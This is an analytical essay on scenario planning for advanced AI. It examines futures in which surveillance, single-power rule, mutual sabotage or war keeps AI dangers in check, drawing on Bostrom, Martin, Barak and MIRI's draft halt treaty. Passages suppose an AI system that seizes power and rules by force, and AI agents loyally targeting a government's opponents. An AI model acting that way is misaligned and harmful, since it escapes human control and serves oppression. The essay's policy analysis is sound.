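# Surveillance, coercion and conflict as stable outcomes in scenario planning for advanced AI

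## What scenario sets are and what counts as a bad but stable outcome

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for an uncertain future. Planners describe a handful of contrasting futures, then check how a policy or strategy would fare in each. The French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began using the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell introduced it to business in the 1970s (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*). More recently, several think tanks and the UK government have applied it to advanced AI.

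AI planners could write scenarios in which people contain the dangers of AI for decades, but do so through mass surveillance, rule by force, mutual sabotage or war. Whether existing AI scenarios give such futures too little weight is an open question. Answering it requires a clear idea of what scenarios are for and a way to distinguish these futures from other bad ones.

### Scenarios and forecasts

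A scenario is a description of a possible future, written to test plans rather than to predict. A scenario set is the handful of scenarios that one exercise publishes together to show the range of possible futures. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, usually made by extending past trends. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science, explains that forecasting models rest on a fixed view of how a system works, so they become less reliable over long periods as the system changes.

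Pierre Wack, who ran Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right. Companies come to rely on them, and then the forecasts fail at the big turning points, when companies need them most. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) cites five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, when in fact it shrank by 1.8%. Wack recommended making uncertainty part of the plan instead of looking for better forecasters.

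Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, points out that AI is hard to forecast because forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened before, and there is no data on how many civilisations have built advanced AI and survived. In one tournament, skilled forecasters and subject experts debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months without reaching agreement. Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios alongside forecasting, partly because seeing which scenarios a strategy works in and which it fails in helps identify the probabilities worth estimating.

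Johansen (2018), a Norwegian defence planner, sets out a basic criterion for scenarios in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*: the future described must be possible under certain assumptions, but it need not be probable. Spaniol and Rowland (2018) collected 77 published definitions for *Defining scenario* and found that they also require scenarios to come in sets and to differ from one another in some way that matters. Planners may therefore leave a future out because it is too similar to one they already have, and not because they think it unlikely.

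### Two ways of building a set

Both common methods start from drivers, which are uncertain factors such as the pace of AI progress. Planners combine values of these drivers to produce scenarios.

In the simpler method, a group lists the drivers that matter most and are hardest to predict, and draws each as a line between two extremes. It then crosses two lines that are independent of each other to make four quadrants, each representing a possible future. For each one, the group works out what politics, work and daily life would look like, chooses a name and writes a story. Shell's French company tried this around 1970. Its planners did not know whether France would liberalise its oil rules or keep them, or whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, so they combined these uncertainties into four scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*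 (2025) gives a more recent example, which crosses whether nations are open or closed with whether the UK leads or follows in innovation.

Scenarios built on only two drivers leave out a great deal, so morphological analysis uses more. Planners list every combination of driver values, then discard and group combinations until a few scenarios remain. In Johansen's illustration, six drivers with four values each produce 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, far too many to read one by one, so planners check the values two at a time. Six drivers form 15 pairs, and each pair of drivers has 16 pairs of values, so 240 judgements cover the whole grid. Each pair of values that cannot coexist rules out 256 combinations. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes this pairwise check as weeding out incompatible relationships, and Johansen reports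 that it often removes more than 90% of the grid.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its AI scenarios this way. Its team narrowed 25 drivers to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a binding international safety agreement exists. This gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. Inconsistency is close to a matter of logic, but implausibility and irrelevance are judgement calls, so the team could discard a future on either ground without showing that it could not happen.

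### Three tests for a bad but stable outcome

A bad but stable outcome is a future in which coercion continues to keep an AI danger in check but causes heavy losses of freedom, lives or benefits. A future must pass three tests to count as one: containment, coercion and persistence.

Containment means that a specific AI danger stays low over a stated period. The danger must be specified because a regime might stop terrorists from designing viruses with AI while its own laboratories lose control of their systems. The period matters because small annual risks accumulate. Convergence Analysis notes that a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to roughly 63% over a century (1 − 0.99^100). Some planners might call the same annual risk contained over ten years, when the total is a little under 10%, but it plainly isn't contained over a century.

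A future meets the coercion test if the danger stays low *mainly* because of surveillance, force, threats or war. The word "mainly" is needed because almost every law has some force behind it. One rough check is to imagine the coercion lifted for a couple of years. If the danger would come back, coercion was the main thing keeping it low. If the danger would stay low anyway, because engineers have made the systems safe or because nearly everyone wants to comply, the future does not meet the test, even if surveillance is widespread.

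A future counts as persistent if no person or group has both the means and the motive to end it. A group counts only if its members can act together. A thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, retold in an EA Forum entry, shows why. Everyone in a certain society must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, and together they could quickly end it, but it lasts because whoever moves first dies.

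The same entry describes three kinds of dystopia that the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes. Alexander's society is an undesired dystopia, which nobody wants. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest, and in a desired dystopia, most people living under it want it. Any of the three could pass the persistence test. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) is concerned with unrecoverable dystopias, which hold little or no value and never end. They are the worst cases of lock-in, which means that institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. A bad but stable outcome may be far less extreme. Thirty years of coercion that most people survive would qualify, and would be long enough to upset most plans.

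### Three routes

A bad but stable outcome could arise through surveillance, rule by a single power, or mutual sabotage or war. The examples below are invented, and serve only to show how the tests apply.

A surveillance scenario could begin when a small group uses a freely downloadable AI model to design a virus that kills two million people. Governments respond by monitoring every computer and laboratory instrument that could help a second group, and AI systems read private messages for signs of intent. For twenty years the police stop every attempt, so the named danger, biological attack with the help of AI, is contained. It is contained by coercion, because copies of the old model remain on private drives and attacks would resume if the monitoring stopped. Legislators could repeal the monitoring, but none of them wants to answer for the next outbreak. Civil liberties groups badly want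 repeal but cannot organise without the authorities reading their plans first. The example passes all three tests, but it would stop passing if someone invented a cheap defence against new viruses, because legislators would then have much less to fear from repeal.

Now suppose that one state is first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and keeps it under control. The state disables every other country's large data centres and stations troops at the chip factories. The named danger, that a rival project loses control of its own system, is low because the troops prevent any rival project from existing. The rulers could end the arrangement but gain from it, while everyone else would like it to end but has no army to match theirs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives two reasons why such a regime might last. Rulers could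 secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters far more easily than from human ones, and a global government would have no competing states to fear. However, the containment is only as reliable as the rulers' control of their own AI, and the example fails the containment test if they lose that control.

Mutual sabotage is the trickiest of the three. Two blocs each believe that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate the other, so each hacks, and occasionally bombs, the data centres where the other is training its largest models. Technicians die, and power cuts spread to hospitals. The named danger, loss of control over a superintelligence, stays low because neither bloc ever gets far enough to build one, and if the attacks stopped, both would race. The arrangement persists for the same reason as the electric-shock society. Both governments would like it to end, and each could call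 off its own attacks, but doing so alone would hand victory to the other side, and neither can make the other stop.

Open war could have the same effect by wrecking chip factories and power stations. The war passes the persistence test only if neither side can win or is willing to settle. A five-year war followed by rebuilding and a new race would only postpone the danger.

### Futures that are easy to confuse with these

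Extinction and loss of control fail the containment test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as a future in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. If the named danger were terrorism, such a future would seem to pass the test, because an AI system that had seized power might well suppress human terrorism by force for centuries. It should still count as loss of control, no matter which dangers the system keeps low.

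Tyranny causes more confusion because it can use the same equipment. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), an analysis of AI systems such as surveillance and predictive policing tools, identifies features that widen a state's coercive capacity and let it repress dissent before it happens. A state can use these powers without reducing any danger from AI. For example, it can watch every citizen while its laboratories develop AI quickly and without safeguards. A scenario about digital authoritarianism therefore counts as a bad but stable outcome only if the regime it describes keeps a particular AI danger in check.

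An agreed pause with light enforcement keeps a danger contained, but it relies too little on coercion to count as coercive containment. Under such a treaty, states might stop AI development beyond some level of capability, inspectors would visit declared data centres, and cheats would lose trade privileges. The danger would stay low mostly because the members want it low. The line between this and coercive containment is blurry, and a real treaty could drift across it if some members left and the rest replaced consent with spying and then with air strikes. A planner who wants a pause has to answer two of the open research questions listed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025): how little intervention in other countries, such as AI-enabled surveillance, would be enough to keep the world stable, and how to avoid lock-in or authoritarianism.

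### What "underweight" could mean

People who say that scenario sets underweight these outcomes could be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the outcomes are absent, that they are present but undeveloped, or that planners give them too low a probability.

Absence is the easiest to check, by applying the three tests to the published sets. But every set leaves out nearly all possible futures. Johansen cites standard advice to use two or three scenarios, or at most four, because decision-makers cannot work systematically with more. An omission is a fault only if the missing future would call for decisions that the included scenarios don't already call for.

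An outcome is undeveloped if the scenario set describes it in less detail than the other scenarios. For example, a surveillance state might get one paragraph, or appear only as a stage on the way to some other catastrophe. A planner can't use the scenario to test a policy unless the text explains who runs the arrangement, what harm it does and why nobody ends it.

The complaint that a probability is too low makes sense only where someone has given a probability. CFG considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it, so the complaint does not fairly apply to that set. Evidence for it has to come from forecasts and surveys that put a number on the outcome, together with an independent reason to think the number should be higher. Counting scenarios cannot replace such estimates, because one surveillance state in a set of ten scenarios does not imply a 10% chance of one.

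## The case that coercive containment is plausible and neglected

The argument that scenario sets neglect coercive containment draws on several writers, most of whom had other aims. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Dangerous capabilities spread until small groups, or even individuals, can use them to kill huge numbers of people.
2. After an attack or a near miss, frightened governments reach for the tools they already have, which are mainly police, spies and armies.
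3. AI makes surveillance and enforcement cheap enough to apply to everyone.
4. Once this works, it removes the pressure to change it. The attacks stop, so the controls look justified, and opponents find it harder to organise.
5. Planners who picture only success or catastrophe will not see this future coming, because it is neither.

Premises 1 to 4 say that such a future is plausible. Only premise 5 is about planners.

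### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

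In his main illustration, Bostrom imagines that when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could try to keep this secret, but other physicists would work it out. If governments closed the physics departments, the banned students would try to guess why. After a few cities were destroyed, governments would confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for having the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. The optimistic scenario would be a bad but stable outcome if the confiscations and raids stopped the bombings.

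Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

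Bostrom considers several ways to reduce the danger and finds that most would only partly work. Slowing especially dangerous research can buy time, but he considers a general end to research unrealistic. Deterrence does not work on people who don't mind getting caught. Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be, and if one user could kill everyone, a single remaining fanatic could still do it.

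That leaves preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing a mass killing, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. Policing alone would do little about a technology that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might make that danger worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

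### Universal monitoring and Bostrom's conditions

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very strong preventive policing could look like. The name comes from a prison design in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In his scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies the wearer's activity and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom notes that the Orwellian name is intentional.

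He writes that if the cost of monitoring fell to about US$140 per person per year, states could monitor the entire world population for less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is an assumption, which he does not derive from the prices of cameras, data storage and staff. He adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing crime and the need for courts and prisons.

Societies might drift into pervasive surveillance because each addition is convenient, or they might build it in a rush after an attack. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But a reliable system would take years to build, and a new vulnerability might come with only hours or days of warning. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and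 accepts that it would carry a risk of oppression even if nobody intended to switch it on. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might be safer than a panicked one begun in a crisis.

Bostrom endorses all this only conditionally. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, it gives a *pro tanto* reason (one that other reasons may outweigh) for stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether these measures would be good overall, and he says almost nothing about their disadvantages because he thinks people already know them well. The reason also supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. He suggests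 that people might start with narrower steps, such as tracking laboratory materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff.

However, he does not require the stabilising power to be legitimate. Under the hypothesis, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency.

Bostrom's argument gives governments a motive for coercive containment only if a black ball arrives and no less drastic defence does. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that AI will produce a black ball in computer security. In a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, partly because even a small charity could have AI agents installing patches and watching its network around the clock. He is less sure about biological weapons,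 because attackers may lack only information, and he does not think companies can keep that information out of openly available models for ever. He wants governments to use the remaining time to build up virus detection, rapid vaccines and screening of DNA orders. Governments would have less reason to watch everyone if these defences worked well.

### Cheap enforcement and two ways for a state to fail

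Until recently, a state that wanted to watch its whole population needed an enormous staff. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, consider what happens when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, replaces that staff. Police often go through camera footage only after someone reports a crime, whereas AI could analyse every feed continuously. Governments would probably enforce existing rules more strictly and monitor more of people's lives.

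At the extreme, this becomes what Bullock and colleagues call "perfect enforcement". Their example is Tesla's 2022 recall of a version of its driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and officers have discretion to let them off, but software makes every case visible to regulators. Bullock and colleagues worry that perfect enforcement would freeze the law as it stands, because discretion leaves room for societies to change. They also think strict enforcement might have a benefit, by exposing bad laws and pushing legislators to reform them. That would be a source of pressure for change that premise 4 leaves out.

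Coercion also depends on people to carry it out, and they sometimes refuse. Barak points out that AI systems told to target a government's opponents would not leak, resign or blow the whistle.

Democracies already use some of these tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including American licence plate readers and British facial recognition vans. The researchers found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as weak safeguards and police use of administrative data, in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between types of regime. Systems spread across many agencies and companies also escaped oversight, because no one was clearly responsible for them. This is good evidence that democracies will adopt AI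 surveillance, but weaker evidence for coercive containment, because none of the six systems is meant to contain a danger from AI.

A state may also fail to gain control. Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only while the state and society balance each other. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan", and one too weak to keep order or provide basic services is an "absent Leviathan". AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government that adopts it quickly could leave decisions to very few people. If private groups adopt it faster, they could use it to hide their money, messages and identities, while billions of AI agents generate more activity than officials can follow.

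*AI and Leviathan Part III*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Hammond works, treats weak states as the default outcome. It predicts that slow governments will fragment or shrink to a few core functions. *AI and Leviathan Part II* says that Western democracies are unlikely ever to adopt controls on AI as strict as China's. It also notes that these democracies leave much invasive monitoring to employers, credit agencies and data brokers.

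A state too weak to govern effectively, an "absent Leviathan", cannot contain much, so this part of the argument counts against coercive containment. But state weakness and coercion could still occur together. A government that can no longer collect taxes properly or run schools might keep surveillance as one of its last working functions, especially if private companies already hold the data.

### Surveillance that outgrows its purpose

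The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes from AI, has published a scenario in which a surveillance state begins for a good reason. Samuel Martin calls it "Freedom in Security" in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. After several near misses with AI, Western countries replace NATO in 2035 with the PLATO Alliance to guard against rogue AI and terrorists who use AI. Small cells keep attacking with biological, cyber and autonomous weapons, so the members set up a temporary surveillance state. Persuasion software that the alliance built to counter foreign propaganda begins to distort its own leaders' judgement. The surveillance state becomes permanent, and the members become hard to distinguish from autocracies.

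Martin explains this as mission creep, in which officials keep extending a tool beyond the purpose that justified it. The original purpose is real, because catching a lone attacker in advance requires watching the whole population. If the threat is serious, some unusual surveillance may be necessary, and outsiders may find it extremely hard to tell when it has gone too far. Martin also notes that people say they dislike being watched but tend to get used to it, and cites the growth of the American security state after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

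He gives this scenario 3 out of 10 for plausibility and says that weaker forms are much more plausible. He describes these scores as first impressions. He finds the danger that would prompt this slide into totalitarianism more plausible, giving 5 out of 10 to a scenario in which cheap, highly destructive weapons spread to terrorists.

"Freedom in Security" passes the coercion and persistence tests, but it may fail the containment test. The attacks continue and intensify after the surveillance begins, and Martin remarks that the response has to be strong but need not be competent. Mission creep alone is therefore a reason to expect tyranny, but a planner needs a separate reason to expect the surveillance to keep the danger low.

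Another of Martin's scenarios comes closer to a bad but stable outcome. An AI company secretly builds a superintelligence that does what the company wants. The company fears that a rival will do the same, so it disables the world's armed forces and sets up an authoritarian world government to prevent a dangerous AI takeover. This regime has a specific danger to contain and the means to contain it. It comes to resist change and crushes dissent. Martin still rates totalitarian scenarios as fairly implausible overall, partly because totalitarian states have been rare.

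### Why an emergency might not end

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that fear would lead to lasting control. Governments do take emergency powers readily. During the COVID-19 pandemic, half of the governments whose constitutions provide for a state of emergency declared one, according to Bjørnskov's *State of Emergency*. But they later lifted their lockdowns, so a defender of the argument has to explain why governments would keep controls adopted out of fear of AI.

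Some evidence suggests that emergencies do lasting damage. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate evidently depends on details of the data or method. Both figures are relative. If a democracy normally had a 4% chance of eroding in a given year, a 75% increase would raise it to 7%, and most emergencies would still pass without erosion. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because an emergency may be a symptom of a democracy already in serious trouble, as the earlier edition notes.

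Case studies are similarly mixed. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* reports a clear link between emergencies and the dismantling of democracy in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. But India's Emergency ended in 1977 after Indira Gandhi called an election and lost. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted it down within hours. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examines 853 emergency declarations and identifies 115 (about 13%) as unlawful. It also finds that autocracies are more likely than democracies to break the rules. Most governments apparently stay within their constitutions, although a lawful emergency can still last a long time.

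The best reply is that most past emergencies had causes that could end, such as a war or an epidemic, whereas published instructions for making a virus stay available. On Bostrom's account, a vulnerability stays open until someone finds an affordable protection or people lose the ability to do the damage.

If ten years pass without an attack, supporters of the surveillance will say that it works, opponents will say that the threat was exaggerated, and legislators won't be able to tell from the record who is right. The only sure way to find out is to switch the system off, which could allow an attack that kills millions. Keeping it on will cost little by then, because the cameras and software will already be in place.

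Fear doesn't always produce control, though. Bostrom himself observes that both superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation throughout the Cold War but achieved only limited disarmament. Barak contrasts the quick reaction to COVID-19 with the slow one to climate change, and suspects that the risks of AI may be gradual, diffuse and politically contested, like those of climate change. Controls can also loosen, as they did in 2015 when the US Congress ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

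Lasting control therefore seems most likely after a sudden, visible attack using a method that is still available and that nobody knows how to defend against. If any of these conditions is missing, a temporary emergency seems more likely.

### Who says that planners have missed it

Most of these writers supply premises for this case but do not criticise scenario sets. Bostrom criticises policy debates instead, for weighing privacy against small terrorist attacks and leaving out threats to civilisation. Bullock and colleagues recommend scenario planning as one way for governments to prepare for AGI, but do not criticise how planners have done it.

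Barak describes five bad futures: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, a global shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many lesser failures combine. He is particularly concerned that measures against one of these can make another worse. Letting only governments and trusted companies use the strongest models might reduce misuse, but it would give those few users great power over everyone else. He thinks that enforcing a pause in AI development through extremely intrusive verification could also concentrate power, though he still wants a verified pause to be one of the options. He was pleasantly surprised that one proposal for such a pause, *AI 2040 Plan A* from the AI Futures Project, also calls for open research and wide access to AI.

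Barak comes nearest to coercive containment in his example of a hot mess. Terrorists use AI in a significant but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and stops the general release of new models, leaving the most advanced AI to the laboratories and national security agencies. China begins a secret programme of its own, each side grows more afraid of the other, and eventually one is tempted to strike first. The restrictions are a step towards war, and Barak does not explore what life would be like if they held for thirty years. His set of scenarios also treats concentrated power only as a harm, never as a way to keep another danger low. The set fits the pattern that premise 5 describes, although Barak does not make that criticism himself.

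Martin comes closest to making this case. He began with a 2019 survey that asked AI researchers to estimate the likelihood of five kinds of AI catastrophe and of an "other" category. The median researcher gave "other" 20%. When Martin read their descriptions of what "other" might include, he found some futures that were "too-stable" and extremely poor, and he added a category for totalitarianism to hold them. The survey's list did omit this category, but the survey was about existential catastrophe and was not a planning exercise.

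Martin too is looking for existential catastrophes, so his list leaves out milder increases in authoritarianism, even though he considers them more likely. It would therefore exclude a surveillance regime that lasted thirty years and then collapsed.

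## The case that the omission is justified or the outcome acceptable

Planners accused of neglecting coercive containment can agree that their scenario sets omit it and defend the omission. Or they can deny that enforced containment is always a bad outcome, in which case some sets may already include it as a success.

### Reasons for leaving it out

A scenario is worth including if it would change what a planner does. Decision-makers can work with only a few scenarios, so adding one means leaving out another. Suppose a ministry already has one in which terrorists use AI, one in which a government uses AI to crush dissent, one in which the great powers fight and one in which things go well. In response, it has decided to screen DNA orders, give courts control over surveillance and keep a hotline open to Beijing. A further scenario, in which a police state stops the terrorists, seems to call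 for the same measures, so the ministry would learn nothing by adding it.

Scenario planning for advanced AI already considers tyranny and war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for instance, rates each of its scenarios for the risks of war and bad lock-in, alongside misuse and loss of control. A planner could reasonably argue that such ratings cover the dangers of coercive containment.

But the right decision can change when tyranny is also keeping a danger low. Legislators should repeal a surveillance state's powers as soon as they can if those powers aren't preventing any danger. If the surveillance stops people from making viruses, though, legislators need vaccines and DNA screening in place first, and someone has to start paying for those years earlier. Similarly, mediators normally want a quick ceasefire, but if two blocs have been bombing each other's data centres, a ceasefire without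 limits on AI would let both go back to racing for superintelligence. A set of scenarios that treats tyranny, war and AI accidents separately gives nobody a reason to prepare for these cases.

Planners may also see coercion as a passing stage. Emergency powers usually end, and two states that sabotage each other's AI projects may eventually negotiate. One of the open questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is what might help states move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement. If coercion leads to a treaty or a collapse, the planner could write a scenario about that outcome and mention the coercion that preceded it. This is a good reason to leave out a regime that lasts three years, but a poor one for leaving out a regime that lasts thirty, because most of the decisions the planner is advising on would be made during it.

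Another worry is that scenarios could influence their readers for the worse. To be useful, a scenario about a working police state has to explain in believable detail which agencies run the system, what the cameras cost and how officials keep public support. Readers who spend a day planning inside that world may come to see it as a normal option, or as the way things are heading anyway. Officials could also use the scenario as a manual. After an attack, ministers may have only days to act and will probably use whatever plan already exists. Bostrom, for example, endorses his monitoring scheme only conditionally, but its price of US$140 per person is much easier to remember than the conditions.

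This worry is a guess about psychology, and the effect could run the other way. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes a surveillance state that works very well, yet people have mostly used its language to object to surveillance. The effect probably depends a lot on whether the scenario shows whom the stability harms, such as a nurse who goes to prison because software misread her messages. Researchers could test this by giving officials different versions of a scenario and asking which powers they would support. Without such evidence, the worry is a good argument for writing carefully and keeping operational details out of public versions, but a weaker one for omitting such scenarios. Ministers can improvise a surveillance state without help from scenario planners, and they may then do so without having thought about how to end it.

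### Enforced containment as a form of victory

The other defence starts from the purpose of AI governance. Convergence Analysis argues that people in the field mostly list outcomes to avoid, and that they should also describe one to aim for. It borrows the military term "theory of victory" to mean an endgame for AI governance and a plausible strategy for reaching it.

The endgame must be a state of "existential security", in which AI poses almost no existential risk, either forever or at least long enough for people to plan the future carefully. Convergence Analysis wants this state to have an expected duration of hundreds or thousands of years. If the expected duration were 500 years and the risk were constant, the chance of failure would be about 0.2% a year and 18% over a century. The endgame should also keep humanity's options open, which rules out locking in a dystopia or even a mediocre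 future, but neither requirement rules out the use of force.

Convergence Analysis discusses three theories of victory and does not choose between them:

- **An AI moratorium:** countries coordinate to prevent AI development beyond a certain threshold, indefinitely.
- **An "AI Leviathan":** a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency enhanced by AI, has the power to enforce existential security. The first developer of such a system might set this up alone, or several might agree to it.
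- **Defensive acceleration:** developers give priority to defensive technology, until the defensive uses of advanced AI lastingly outpace the offensive ones.

People made similar proposals about nuclear weapons. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could use its temporary superiority to disarm every country that would not join it in a close alliance. He thought this might take one or two brief wars. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war and argued for a world government.

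Enforcement would be easy for an AI Leviathan, since nobody without advanced AI could resist it. Convergence Analysis worries that any mistake in the Leviathan's design might be permanent. Hammond would limit its powers so that people keep control of it, but a malicious or unwise person could then misuse that control.

Convergence Analysis also says a Leviathan isn't worth building when the first transformative AI system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. This seems to compare the wrong numbers. Suppose the system has a 30% chance of bad goals and the moratorium has a 20% chance of success. The rule would then favour a moratorium with an 80% chance of failure over a Leviathan with a 30% chance of failure. It would make more sense to compare the two chances of failure and how bad each failure would be. A failed moratorium might leave time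 to try something else, whereas an AI system with bad goals might not.

Good defences would leave little need for surveillance, but defensive acceleration may still involve some coercion. Convergence Analysis expects that governments would have to ban some offensive technologies outright. If they also had to slow offensive AI in every country, they would face the same coordination problem as under a moratorium.

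All three theories therefore involve some compulsion, and a moratorium or a Leviathan involves a lot. By these standards, a strictly enforced halt could be the good outcome in a set of scenarios, as long as people could lift it later.

### The terms of one proposed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has worked out what a halt might involve. Its staff think superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They offer the draft as an end goal and do not expect governments to adopt it soon.

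The general idea has some support outside MIRI. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on US and British bills that seek a ban. MIRI's newsletter *Announcing* (2026) quotes the AI company Anthropic as supporting an option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI.

Scher and colleagues measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Developers could train models freely up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to show officials their code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They could not train models above 10²⁴ FLOP unless officials made an exception for something they considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. People could keep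 using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are tight. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study, but the summary repeated them unchanged in May 2026. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in conference proceedings that July, they still judged that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately.

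Governments would enforce the training limits by controlling chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cheat with a small hidden cluster could make only slow progress. Member states would have 120 days to bring all larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which they would update at least every 90 days, though an appendix allows two years for tracking down the smallest clusters. Inspectors could use cameras and power measurements to check what the registered chips were doing, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

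Chip controls would not work for long on their own, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about 0.6 of an H100 (16 ÷ 3³) after three years to give the same protection. One H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, according to MIRI, so the limit would reach home computers after about four years. The title of a December 2025 post on MIRI's governance blog suggests that the computing power needed to match existing models ("catch-up" progress) might fall by a factor of as much as 60 each year. The limit would then reach home computers in about one year.

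The agreement therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach anything that officials classified as prohibited, and each country would penalise offenders. American and Chinese officials could interview former researchers in these areas and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, though about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

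Members could also request short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Both countries would also run their own intelligence operations to look for cheating, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

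### States that refuse or leave

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, but those states could still rent computing power from monitored data centres. If an outside state trained a model above the limits without authorisation, members would assume it was trying to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose.

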